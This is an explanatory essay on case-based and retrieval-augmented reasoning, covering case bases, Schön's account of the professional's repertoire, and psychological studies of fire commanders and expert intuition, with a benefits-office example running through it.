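# Case-based and retrieval-augmented reasoning in familiar and new situations

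## Background: cases, rules and new situations

Case-based reasoning means deciding what to do by recalling a similar past situation and reusing what one did then. People routinely reason this way, and since the early 1980s artificial intelligence researchers have written programs that do so too. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gives the example of a physician who examines a patient and remembers another he treated two weeks before. The earlier diagnosis and treatment are a good place to start if the two patients share important symptoms, but not if they share only a hair colour. In another example, a financial consultant facing a difficult credit decision remembers a company that was in similar trouble and recommends refusing the loan.

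The consultant could instead apply a general rule about debt and income, or give the application to a neural network, which would produce an answer without looking up any past loan. Cases are appealing because they are concrete, but there may be no similar one. They are topical again because developers now build software agents on language models and let them consult records of earlier work. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) reports renewed interest in cases among researchers who study such agents.

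### What a case contains

A case is a record of one past situation, what somebody did in it and, usually, how it turned out. The case base is the set of cases that a person or program can search. Janet Kolodner, who built one of the first case-based programs, defined a case in 1993 as a "contextualized piece of knowledge representing an experience that teaches a lesson", where the lesson must be relevant to the reasoner's goals. *Representation in case-based reasoning* (Bergmann, Kolodner and Plaza, 2006) lists the five parts she thought a full case should have: the situation and the goal in it, the solution (sometimes with the steps that led to it), the result of carrying it out, an explanation of that result, and the lessons. Many systems store only a problem and a solution.

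Cases also differ in form. Some are plain text, such as old bug reports, and others are elaborate structures of objects and the relations between them. The simplest form uses the same list of features for every case, with a value for each feature. Cases in this form are easy to compare, but the comparison leaves out anything that isn't on the list.

In an invented example, an official in a benefits office decides whether to accept applications that arrive after the deadline. For each past application, the office has recorded how many days late it was, whether the applicant had documented an illness, whether the office had sent a reminder, what the official decided, and how well the decision turned out on a scale from −10 to 10.

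| Case | Days late | Documented illness | Reminder sent | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | no | granted | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | no | yes | refused | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | yes | yes | granted | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | no | no | refused | −4 |
| 5 | 3 | no | no | granted | −6 |

Without the last column, the table would only record past practice, and an official who followed it would copy the refusal in case 4 as readily as the grant in case 1. Bad results are worth keeping too, because they show which decisions not to repeat. Aamodt and Plaza describe a drilling engineer who has been through two blow-outs (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well). When the measurements start to look familiar, the engineer remembers a mistake from one of those blow-outs and avoids it.

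Each row, though, shows the result of only the decision that was made. Granting case 5 turned out badly, at −6, but nobody knows whether refusing it would have been better or worse.

### Cases and rules

A rule fixes a decision in advance for every situation that meets some condition. For example, the benefits office might have a rule to refuse any application more than seven days late unless the applicant has documented an illness, and to grant all others. The official can apply it by checking the days and the illness, without remembering earlier applicants. Rule-based programs chain many such rules together, so that the conclusion of one supplies the condition of the next. David Leake's *CBR in Context* (1996) contrasts case-based reasoning with this approach. A case-based program draws mainly on a memory of specific episodes, finding the most relevant ones and adapting them to produce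 a new solution.

The two methods generalise at different times. Whoever writes the seven-day rule has to decide which features count and where to set the cutoff before the next application arrives. An official who works from cases can wait until it arrives, and then needs to settle only the questions it raises.

The seven-day rule does poorly on the cases in the table. It would have repeated both decisions that ended badly (the refusal in case 4 and the grant in case 5) and reversed the refusal in case 2, which ended well. It is hard to tell from five files what rule would do better. Cases 4 and 5 differ only in the number of days, and read naively they suggest being lenient with the applicant who was twelve days late and strict with the one who was three days late. No office would adopt that as a rule. Probably something else about those two applicants mattered and nobody wrote it down.

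Leake gives several arguments for preferring cases to rules where rules are hard to obtain. Experts often resist reducing their knowledge to rules but will gladly tell "war stories". In a field that nobody understands well, the rules will be faulty, whereas a case at least records something that happened. A case base also has to cover only the problems that come up, while a set of rules should cover all that could. These are good arguments, but they are strongest when the new problem is close to an old one. Otherwise the old solution has to be adapted, and Leake concedes that programs usually do this with rules, which somebody still has to write. A single case also doesn't guarantee that the next one will go the same way.

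Law complicates the contrast because a past decision can be a precedent, which constrains later decisions whether or not it turned out well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a private person normally looks back at an old decision because it seems a reliable short cut to the right answer, and will drop it if it looks mistaken. Courts and other institutions, however, often follow an old decision even when they think it was wrong. For the benefits official, case 4 is a warning against refusing if it is only a guide, but a reason to refuse again if it is a precedent.

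Some legal theorists hold that a precedent is simply a rule that a court lays down when it decides a dispute. One difficulty is identifying that rule. In a well-known case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. The rule could cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A court's reasoning usually favours one reading, though not always clearly.

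Common-law courts may also "distinguish" a precedent, which is another difficulty for the view that precedents are rules. Even when the new facts fall within the old ruling, a later court can decline to follow it by pointing to another difference between the cases and making a narrower ruling that still fits the old result. Rules do not ordinarily allow this. Defenders of the rule view can reply that the later court has a limited power to amend the rule, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lawyers do not usually think of distinguishing as changing the law.

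Both difficulties arise because no two cases are identical. Calling two cases the same means that they match in the relevant respects, and the cases alone do not determine which respects are relevant. Case 3, for example, could equally be about illness, a ten-day delay, or an applicant who answered a reminder.

### Practical judgement

Practical judgement is deciding what to do in a particular situation when no rule settles it. Sometimes there is no rule at all, but more often the rule is incomplete. For example, regulations may allow a late application "for good reason", and an official has to decide whether a sprained wrist is a good reason.

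Aristotle observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a person who knew only the general formula, to do neither too much nor too little but what the right rule prescribes, "would be none the wiser", like someone who asks which medicines to take and is told to take whatever the medical art prescribes. Similarly, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anybody's health than someone who knows that chicken is wholesome. He thinks the young can be good mathematicians but not practically wise because practice deals with particulars, which become familiar through experience.

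Aristotle still values general knowledge. A person can be wrong about the general truth (that heavy water is bad) or about the particular one (that this water is heavy). He wants the wise person to have both kinds of knowledge, but prefers the particular kind if only one is possible. He likens the grasp of the particular to perception, and does not claim that experience consists of separate episodes that one looks up and compares. The idea that experience works through remembered cases goes further than Aristotle and is modern. Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think as they work, used the term "repertoire" for the stock of examples, images, understandings and actions they draw on.

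### Knowledge in weights and knowledge in a store

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training it means showing it examples and adjusting the weights a little each time so that its answers improve. A network trained on thousands of late applications could answer "grant" or "refuse" to a new one, but it would contain no separate record of any earlier application for an official to read, because each example only adjusted the weights.

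A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It continues an input piece by piece, using both its weights and the input itself, which can include past cases.

A program commonly uses embeddings to find the right texts to include. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, made so that texts with related meanings have lists that are close together. The program can then compare two texts by the distance or angle between their lists, even if the texts have few words in common.

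Retrieval means selecting stored items that seem relevant to the present situation. A clerk who pulls files from a cabinet does this, as does a program that ranks stored embeddings by their closeness to a new one. In retrieval-augmented generation, the program places the retrieved text in a language model's input, and the model uses that text to write its answer.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the practical consequences of keeping experience in weights or in a store for agents, which are language models that act in steps and use tools. With a store, one can correct, date or delete a single record without changing the model. Experience in the weights is hard to locate, which makes it much harder to trace or remove, and further training can damage what the network learned earlier. However, the weights need no search, and what they hold may carry over to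 situations unlike the example that produced the change. Experience in a store can also be forgotten in practice, because as the store fills up, an old record can rank so low that no search retrieves it.

Language-model agents have a particular need for a store. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, list the lack of memory between interactions among these agents' weaknesses. There is less agreement about what to store. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* reports that most systems show the model old cases as examples to imitate, and argues for extracting and keeping the professional knowledge that a case contains. For the benefits office, this would mean storing a sentence such as "documented illness usually justifies a short delay" beside the five rows or in place of them. Such a sentence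 covers more situations than any single row, but it is close to being a rule and can be wrong in the same way.

### When no stored case is similar

According to Leake, case-based reasoning rests on two assumptions: similar problems have similar solutions, and the problems a reasoner meets tend to recur, so future problems will resemble those already stored. When both assumptions hold, remembering past cases is useful.

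Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from or stored and those it now meets. For example, a benefits office would face one kind of shift if a new law brought in applicants unlike any it had dealt with before. The old cases may then be useless, or they may cause negative transfer, which means doing worse with past experience than without it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* names negative transfer as a hazard for agents whose store has grown while their tasks have changed.

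Leake thinks that case-based reasoning can still help when the present situation resembles no stored case. As problems become less familiar, he argues, it turns from simple reuse into something more creative. His most familiar case is a two-year-old who, asked at a street corner which way to go, picks the direction that led to a doughnut the day before. A less familiar one is that of the 1990s commentators who asked whether Bosnia would be another Vietnam, and the least familiar is a headline that asked the same about Windows 95. People evidently do use remote cases, but these examples don't establish whether doing so improves their judgment, especially since a headline writer loses nothing by a poor comparison.

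The official, who can lose something, now has three new applications to decide.

| Application | Days late | Documented illness | Reminder sent | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 9 | yes | no | open | unknown |
| F | 9 | no | no | open | unknown |
| L | 60 | no | no | open | unknown |

N matches no row of the first table exactly, but it has near neighbours. It is about as late as case 3 and, like case 1, it has a missing reminder. The applicants in both of those cases were ill.

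F was late because a flood had stopped the post, but the table has no column for floods, so F looks like an ordinary late application, close to case 4. An official who reads the letter will notice the flood, but a program that compares only the listed features will treat F like any other application that came nine days late from a healthy applicant who had no reminder.

L fits the columns, but its sixty-day delay is far longer than the longest on file, which is twelve days. A search for the most similar case will still return one, because some row is always the nearest, however distant. The official then has to decide whether that row is relevant to L.

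## Schön's account of the professional's repertoire

Donald Schön, an American philosopher who taught urban planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) to describe what skilled professionals know but have trouble putting into words. He argued against what he called technical rationality, the view that professionals take a problem as given and solve it by applying general knowledge from research. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) quotes his objection that problems "do not present themselves to the practitioner as givens". Schön thought the professional first has to make a problem out of a puzzling and uncertain situation.

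Schön used the term reflection-in-action for thinking about what one is doing while that thinking can still affect the result. The term became very popular, especially in teacher training. Newman (2020), in *Teacher learning*, reports a complaint from the 1990s that people were calling any thinking about one's work "reflective". Schön meant something narrower, and the repertoire is central to it.

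### The puzzle of the unique case

Schön asks how someone can use what they already know in a situation they take to be unique. His two examples are an experienced architect, whom he calls Quist, and an experienced supervisor of psychotherapists.

1. The professional treats the situation as unique and yet plainly uses past experience in it.
2. The professional can't be applying a rule drawn from that experience. To apply a rule is to treat the situation as one more member of a familiar class, which means ignoring whatever makes it unique.
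3. Nor can the professional make up a new description from nothing. Schön finds it unclear what that would even mean.
4. So experience must enter in some other way. Schön proposes that the professional sees the new situation as one already in the repertoire.
5. Someone who sees the new situation as an old one can also act in it as in the old one, with variations.

The claim about rules is the weakest part of this argument. A person can combine several rules, or apply one and then correct for what it leaves out. Quist has rules about where to use different kinds of trees, and he puts much of what he meets into ordinary categories such as slope, wall and classroom. Schön acknowledges this, so by "unique" he seems to mean that the professional has no ready category for the situation as a whole, even though it has things in common with others. A combination of rules might still be enough to deal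 with such a situation, and Schön doesn't show otherwise. Remembered examples are a plausible alternative, though, because an example preserves the way the parts fitted together.

### Seeing-as and doing-as

A repertoire in Schön's sense is broader than a case base, because only some of it has the form of complete cases. It includes all the experience a person can draw on to understand and act. Quist's repertoire includes sites he has seen, buildings he knows, and design problems he has met and his solutions to them. The supervisor's includes patients he has treated or read about, the kinds of stories patients tell, and what he has tried and how patients responded.

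In Schön's account, someone who sees one situation as another finds the two both alike and different, but can't at first say in what respect. The benefits official might see application F, which was late because a flood had stopped the post, as like the applications from people who were ill. If a colleague asked why, the official might answer, after some thought, that something prevented the applicant from sending the form in both situations, a likeness that the office's table doesn't show.

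Schön takes the idea from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made "paradigm" a common word. Kuhn noticed that physics students often read a chapter, felt that they had understood it, and then couldn't solve the problems at the end. They knew Newton's second law, F = ma (force equals mass times acceleration), but the law takes a different form in each kind of problem. For a freely falling body it becomes

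mg = m(d²s/dt²)

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, s the distance fallen and t the time. For a simple pendulum it becomes

mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²)

where l is the length of the string and θ is its angle from the vertical. A student who has memorised F = ma still has to pick out the right forces and accelerations each time. According to Kuhn, students learn to do so by working through problems until they can see a new one as like one they have already solved. He called these solved problems exemplars.

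Kuhn thought researchers work the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see a swinging pendulum as like that ball. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of small ones joined together. Daniel Bernoulli later worked out how water flows from an opening in a tank by seeing the flow as like Huygens's pendulum.

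Schön also adopts Kuhn's claim that people perceive a likeness before they have any criteria for it. This order is psychological, in that a student sees the pendulum as like the ball before being able to explain why. It is also logical, because the likeness doesn't depend on the explanation, which the student gets afterwards by comparing the two problems. Schön therefore warns against assuming that Quist must unconsciously have known from the start what was wrong with his student's site and how to fix it.

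The psychological claim is easy to believe, since people often recognise a resemblance they can't explain. The logical claim is more doubtful. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that calling things similar is largely uninformative unless one specifies in what respect. Someone who can't name a respect may still be responding to one, which an observer could in principle identify.

Another of Kuhn's examples suggests a limit to judging by likeness. A child out walking with his father learns to tell swans, geese and ducks apart, without needing a definition of a swan, because the father names birds he points to or corrects the child's guesses. Kuhn thought this works because the birds fall into separate groups with a gap between them. If a continuous series of birds ran from swan to goose, the child would need a criterion for where to draw the line. An unfamiliar situation may well lie in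 the gap between known groups, where an impression of likeness is least reliable.

Physics students also have an advantage over architects because their textbook problems have accepted answers, so a teacher can tell them when a likeness they have seen isn't useful. An architect with an unusual site has no answer to look up and must find out some other way whether the comparison is useful.

### Quist and Petra

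Schön's main example is a conversation in an architecture school's design studio. Newman notes that Schön returned to it repeatedly in his publications, and that another critic, Michael Eraut, called it Schön's favourite. Petra, the student, is designing an elementary school for a sloping site. She started with six classrooms, found them too small, and joined them into three L-shaped units, which she also preferred for educational reasons. She is stuck because she can't fit the shape of the building to the slope.

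Quist lays tracing paper over Petra's sketches and talks while he draws. He calls the site "screwy" and tells her to begin by imposing some order on it, even an arbitrary one, because she can always break it open later. He draws the L-shaped units in parallel and then looks at how they fit the slope. The ground drops by about fifteen feet at most from one end of the classrooms to the other, so the levels could be as much as five feet apart, roughly the height of a child. That leaves room for nooks where the levels change and for a gallery overlooking the spaces below. Quist likes the gallery more as he goes on, and by the end he treats this apparently minor feature as the main source of the building's order. Petra agrees that the original shape had held her up.

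Schön believes that when Quist calls the site screwy, he is already seeing it as one or more sites he knows and adapting strategies he has used before. This is an interpretation, since Quist names no earlier site when he proposes the parallel layout. His clearest reference to a precedent comes later, when the gallery is already on the paper and he remarks that it is the sort of thing the Finnish architect Alvar Aalto would invent to give a building some order. The comparison may have helped Quist judge the idea, but it is weak evidence about how he came up with it.

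In the psychotherapy example, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) describes a patient who feels stuck in a relationship with a man, and the resident feels that the therapy is stuck too. The supervisor asks whether the patient gets stuck with her therapist in the same way as with her boyfriend, and from then on treats the therapy as a place where patient and therapist can examine the trouble directly. Psychoanalysts have long taught that patients repeat old relationships with their therapists, so a sceptic could say that the supervisor was applying a rule. In Schön's view, the supervisor knows many such patterns but treats the patient as "a universe of one". The general idea suggests where to look, but the supervisor still has to work out from the patient's stories how she gets stuck.

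### Testing the comparison

After describing the repertoire, Schön says that seeing-as "is not enough", a point that summaries often omit. Seeing-as gives the professional a new way of looking at the situation and something to try, but only action will show whether either is any good. Reflection-in-action therefore always involves experiment, of which Schön distinguishes three kinds.

In an exploratory experiment, someone acts just to see what happens, without predicting anything. A child poking at an unfamiliar object does this, as does an artist who puts two colours side by side to see how they look. In a move-testing experiment, someone acts to bring about a particular change. A carpenter who wants a frame to stand firm fastens a board across one corner, and the move succeeds if the frame stops wobbling.

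A move can also have results that the person didn't intend, so getting the intended result isn't enough to make it a success. Schön mentions a parent who gives a crying child a coin. The child stops crying, but also learns that crying is a way to get money. So the person has to ask both "Did I get what I intended?" and "Do I like what I got?" Unintended results can also be good, as when Quist's changes of level produce a gallery that he had not set out to design.

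A hypothesis-testing experiment is meant to decide between competing explanations. The carpenter would be doing one if he moved the board to find out whether the frame was firm because the board ran diagonally or because there was more wood in it. Scientists do this under controlled conditions, but a professional usually can't hold everything else constant and is more interested in changing the situation than in explaining it.

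Schön says that one action in professional practice often serves three purposes at once. When Quist draws the parallel units on the slope, he is exploring what the site would be like with them, trying to produce a workable layout, and testing his guess that this geometry will fit the slope. He can stop once he likes the result, even if he has not found out why it works, whereas a scientist would have to keep going. Stopping there makes sense for someone who needs a building, but it may leave the professional with the wrong explanation of why the action succeeded.

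Schön describes design as a conversation because the designer makes a move, notices its consequences, and takes them into account in the next move. He calls these consequences, especially the unintended ones, the situation's "back-talk". In *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, an interview with John Bennett, he says there is "no direct path between the designer's intention and the outcome". The designer comes to understand and appreciate new things about the problem by working on it.

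Sometimes the back-talk leads the professional to replace the problem, which Schön calls reframing. Quist replaces Petra's problem of how to make the building follow the slope with that of how to impose a geometry on the slope and then use the differences in level. Both describe the same site, so checking them against it won't show that one is true and the other false. Schön suggests asking instead whether the professional can solve the new problem, whether they like the solution, whether the situation now makes sense, and whether the new framing agrees with their basic values and theories. He adds that the framing should keep the inquiry going.

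These questions leave a lot to the professional's own taste. The reasoning may also be circular, because Quist changes the site on paper to fit his idea and then judges the idea by the result. Schön recognizes this danger and says that professionals do try to make the situation conform to their hypothesis, but must remain open to evidence that it won't. The slope does constrain Quist to some extent, since he can't treat a fifteen-foot drop as a five-foot one.

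However, Quist does all of this on tracing paper. Schön calls a drawing a virtual world, meaning a simplified stand-in for the real one, and moves in it are quick, easy and reversible. Quist can move a classroom in seconds and put it back if he dislikes the effect. But he learns only about what the drawing represents, or what experience has taught him to read into it. He doesn't find out whether children use the nooks or whether the ground drains badly. Schön recognises that designers have to learn where drawings are unreliable, and they presumably learn this from completed buildings.

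### How a repertoire grows

Schön thinks that every such episode adds to the repertoire. After his session with Petra, Quist knows one more awkward site and one more way of dealing with it, which he can vary on later sites. In Schön's view, this is how experience of a unique case carries over to other cases, without first having to yield a general principle.

Like the benefits official working from cases, Quist can wait until he sees the next site to decide which features of Petra's site mattered. A principle drawn from Petra's site might have left out a detail that turns out to be useful at the next one.

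On this account, the range of a repertoire matters more than years of experience. An architect who has designed forty similar schools on flat land may have little to draw on when given a steep site. Schön also warns that as work becomes routine, professionals stop thinking about it. They may stop noticing whatever doesn't fit their usual categories, and can then repeat a mistake for years.

Quist's own teaching is a difficulty for the claim about principles, because he gives Petra several. Besides advising her to start with an arbitrary order, he tells her to work back and forth between the single unit and the whole building. These are general statements, and he evidently expects them to help her with other buildings. Schön could reply, as Kuhn does about F = ma, that Petra wouldn't know what counts as a good arbitrary order if she had never seen anyone impose one. That seems right, but it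 shows only that principles need examples, not that people can do without principles.

A remembered success, like a row in the benefits office's table, also omits how the alternative would have turned out. Quist spent less effort on Petra's idea of following the slope than on his own layout, so he can't know that her idea would have been worse.

### Critics of the account

#### The language of reflection

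Newman mainly disputes the idea that reflection-in-action is a process inside a person. He examines an example from Schön's later book *Educating the Reflective Practitioner* (1987), in which a mother claps and her baby claps along, speeding up or slowing down when she does. Schön thinks the baby must "somehow" match what it sees to what it feels from within, and he calls this an on-the-spot inquiry and a form of reflection-in-action. Newman replies that Schön only infers the inquiry. He argues that another baby might copy its mother without reflecting, and that no test could distinguish a baby who reflects from one who doesn't.

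Newman adds an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose later philosophy Schön thought he was building on. Newman argues that the baby would already need a private inner language to translate what it sees into its own movements. But nobody could check whether someone was using such a language correctly, so its words would mean nothing. Newman concludes that Schön's idea of reflection isn't needed to explain what Schön observed and couldn't explain it. He would keep the detailed case studies and describe learning as joining a shared practice with its own words, actions and standards.

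The argument about private language seems to claim too much. A process inside a person, such as keeping one's balance, need not be a language. Schön says explicitly that the baby can imitate without being able to say how the two actions are similar, and Newman quotes him on this. The complaint about inference is more serious because it also applies to Quist. "He saw the site as one he knew" explains nothing if it just means that he found a good solution quickly.

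A defender of Schön can answer that the claim about the repertoire is testable even if the claim about the baby isn't. If remembered examples guide designers, those who have seen different examples should respond differently to the same site. Schön doesn't make this comparison, but psychologists studying experts have controlled which examples people see.

Newman also disputes what Schön says about Petra. Schön compares her to Meno in Plato's dialogue, who asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Schön thinks a beginner can't yet understand what designing means, and that her teacher can't explain it to her. Newman points out that Petra has prepared drawings and can tell Quist how she is stuck. He also reports, from a 1978 doctoral thesis, that she already had a mathematics degree, had taught high school mathematics for six years and had gone to evening lectures on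 architecture.

This is a good objection to the paradox, but it somewhat supports the idea of a repertoire. A former teacher designing a school has years in classrooms to draw on, and Petra preferred her L-shaped units partly for educational reasons. She may have lacked experience with difficult sites but not with schools.

Newman agrees with an earlier critic, Carey Philpott, that Schön pays too little attention to the social side of professional learning. Schön does tend to write as if each professional had a private stock of examples, but architects share many of their examples, which is why Quist can mention Aalto to a student and expect her to follow.

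#### Time

Eraut objects in *Schön Shock* (1995) that Schön neglects time. A teacher in a crowded classroom has to make many decisions within seconds, which leaves very little time to reflect. When people have more time, they usually step back to think, and Eraut doubts that this should count as reflection *in* action. Quist and Petra's tutorial over a drawing is an example of this slower kind of thinking.

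Schön partly anticipated this. He defines the "action-present" as the period in which acting can still make a difference to the situation. It lasts a moment for a tennis player but can last weeks or months for an architect or a lawyer. By this definition, Quist is reflecting in action because the design is still open. Schön also thinks people can learn to reflect even in a short pause, as a good tennis player does before choosing a shot. In answer to the fear that thinking about an action will paralyse it, he writes that practitioners "do, without paralysis, reflect-in-action".

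The definition keeps the term usable but makes it much less distinctive. If the action-present can last for months, almost any thinking done before it is too late to affect the outcome will qualify, including an afternoon spent reading old files. Eraut's point about short decisions still holds, but it applies more to Schön's account of testing moves than to his account of recognising situations. Recognition takes very little time, so a nurse with ten seconds to act can see a patient as like an earlier one and do what worked then, but she can't also try several moves and compare the results. Under pressure, people may have to rely on seeing-as without the tests that Schön thought it needed.

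#### A small number of episodes

Schön built his account on close readings of a few episodes, most of which show a senior professional helping a junior one. Teachers talk about what they are doing, which helps an observer, but Quist may work differently when he is alone. Schön also chose the episodes himself, and the judgment that Quist is a "master designer" of "unfailing virtuosity" is his own. He doesn't show an equally experienced architect whose first impression of a site was wrong and stayed wrong, or compare architects with different repertoires.

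In Schön's defence, a few episodes are enough to show that a kind of thinking occurs, and a detailed transcript can reveal steps that a survey would miss. He also studied more professions than his two best-known examples suggest, including, according to Bennett, psychiatrists, social workers, architects and jazz musicians. But his material can only suggest the stronger causal claims that skill depends on the range of a person's repertoire and that examples carry over to unique situations without the help of principles.

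### What a machine would have to reproduce

Lewis and Sarkadi use Schön, among others, to ask what a reflective machine would need. One of their examples is an Amazon recruiting program, trained on the company's past hiring decisions, that discriminated by gender for technical jobs. The program could repeat recruiters' decisions but could not assess whether they should have made them. In April 2023, Lewis and Sarkadi concluded that reflection was "utterly missing from current mainstream AI". They were writing mainly about systems with no component that examines the system's own behaviour, and before agents that record their results became common.

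Newman's criticism makes the task somewhat easier, because if Schön's observations don't require a hidden inner process, a machine only has to reproduce what Quist can be seen to do. A machine with only the first three abilities below could see-as and do-as, but it couldn't find out that a comparison was bad.

1. **Keeping a varied store.** Schön's repertoire includes images, patterns and ways of acting as well as complete cases. Many near-copies of one case would add little to it.
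2. **Comparing whole situations without a fixed list of features.** Embeddings allow a comparison without anyone naming the respects in advance, but two texts can be close for reasons that don't matter to the decision.
3. **Varying the old action.** Quist doesn't copy an earlier building onto Petra's site.
4. **Trying something and observing the result.** This could happen in the real situation or in a cheap model of it, like Quist's drawing. A program that gives one answer and never learns what came of it can't do this.
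5. **Judging unintended results.** The program would have to notice both the unplanned gallery and the child who has learned to cry for money, and tell the welcome surprise from the unwelcome one.
6. **Replacing the problem.** Petra was working on the wrong question. A program that only searched for better ways to fit a building to a slope would have stayed stuck with her.
7. **Adding the episode to the store.** The record would need to include the moves that failed and the change of problem, since the finished drawing shows neither.

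## What studies of people show about remembered cases

Schön's episodes suggest that professionals act on remembered examples, and that this helps them even in unfamiliar situations. Psychologists have tested both ideas. Some asked experienced people about decisions they had made at work, while others controlled which cases people saw before a test.

### Fireground commanders

In 1985, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco began studying how fire officers make decisions when they have very little time. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), they interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents. Each officer first told the whole story of a difficult incident. The interviewers then went back over it to find decision points, meaning moments when the officer could have acted differently. They found 156 and asked what the officer had noticed at each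 one and whether he had considered doing anything else.

Most officers considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two at a time. At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. Officers compared options at only 18 points and had to devise a new course of action at the other 11.

Klein and colleagues used the term "recognition-primed decision" for the usual pattern. The officer sees the situation as typical of some kind, such as a house fire, and so has an idea of what is causing what, what will happen next and how one normally responds. If there is time, he imagines carrying out the usual response. He then uses it, changes it, or rejects it and considers the next most usual one. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most important claim is that experience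 can make the first option a person thinks of a plausible one.

One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging on the supports of a sign. He thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down, so fastening it would have meant moving her dangerously. A standard strap had the same drawback. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters wear on ladders, which fasten easily from behind, and he decided to use one within a minute of arriving. But ladder belts fit sturdy people in thick coats, and the woman slipped through hers, fortunately into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had adapted what he knew to an unusual situation, but because he considered one option at a time, he settled on a worse one than he could have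 had.

Recognizing a situation also gives people expectations, which can alert them when something is wrong. Another officer sprayed water on what looked like the source of a house fire, but it had little effect. He noticed that the house was very hot and strangely quiet, and ordered his crew out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they usually do.

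These findings support Schön's claim that professionals can see a situation as familiar and act on it without applying an explicit rule. They give less support to the idea that professionals recall individual cases. The interviewers asked specifically about earlier incidents and found only three that had guided a decision. In one, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered one that had fallen in another fire, and moved the crowd back. Klein and colleagues suggest that officers have seen so many similar fires that their memories have merged into general types. But interviews can't rule out that officers are also influenced by particular fires without realising it.

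The interviews have other weaknesses. The officers were describing past events, some of them years old, and the interviewers often had to suggest the alternatives. Nobody formally checked whether different coders would classify the answers the same way, or systematically assessed whether the decisions were right. Klein and colleagues therefore presented their model as a hypothesis.

In one incident, which was unfamiliar to everyone at the scene, a huge tank at an oil pumping station burst and caught fire in midwinter, with no water on the site and very little foam. The local chiefs didn't know what to do for two days and spent the third just planning. The fire took a week to contain, largely with the help of consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do. Of the 22 decision points in this fire, the officers recognised a familiar situation at 10, compared options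 at 8 and devised new ones at 4. They had compared or devised options at only 17 of the 134 decision points in the other incidents. Experience of ordinary fires evidently didn't carry over well to this one. But this was only one fire, and six small-town companies fought it with no clear commander, which must have caused some of the trouble.

### When to trust experience

Klein's fieldwork left him impressed by experts. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgment, had formed the opposite view as a young man in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, but their later results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to explain how both could be right.

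They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and that people acquire it only under two conditions:

- **The environment must be regular.** There must be stable relations between things a person could notice and what happens later, or between those things and the results of possible actions. The relations may be statistical, as in poker.
- **The person must have an adequate opportunity to learn them.** This takes long practice with quick and clear feedback.

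Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, and researchers who questioned them about specific babies found signs that were not yet in the medical literature. People who predict the prices of individual shares get plenty of practice but have few regularities to learn, because prices already reflect public information.

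Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease, which would have made his record of past cases look excellent.

Schön's professions meet the two conditions unevenly, often within a single job. An architect such as Quist works with slopes and walls that behave regularly, and he can see at once from a drawing whether the classrooms fit. He may wait years to find out whether children use the nooks, or never find out, and by then much else about the school will have changed. His intuition about the layout should therefore be more reliable than his intuition about how children will use it. A jazz musician, by contrast, hears within a bar or two whether a phrase has worked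 with the rest of the band.

The psychotherapy supervisor is in a more difficult position. Kahneman and Klein say that therapists may get plenty of feedback on some short-term judgments, but that feedback on their long-term failures is slow, sparse and ambiguous. They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists clinical psychologists and psychiatrists among the professions in which experienced people judged poorly. The supervisor may well be good at predicting how a patient will respond to a question, but that is little reason to trust his prediction of how she will be living in five years. Schön praises the skill of the professionals he watched without distinguishing between these kinds of judgment.

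Where regularities are weak, a formula is often better than an expert or a remembered case. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgments with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgments were more accurate in 63 studies and about equally accurate in 65, and the humans were better in only 8. A formula can capture a slight tendency across many cases and apply it consistently, while a person may answer differently when given the same case twice. But a formula needs a body of similar cases, and conditions that stay much the same.

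Even professionals who meet both conditions have trouble with new situations, because a person can be expert in one part of a job and not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Good physicians sometimes notice that a patient fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search. However, people with no relevant experience can have intuitions that feel just as convincing, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an old case applies. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a later review by Larrick and Feiler, finds a clear consensus that expertise of this kind develops only under conditions that can be specified.

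### Earlier patients

Researchers can use medical diagnosis to test whether individual cases influence people. They can control which patients a doctor has recently read about or seen in photographs, and then check the doctor's answers.

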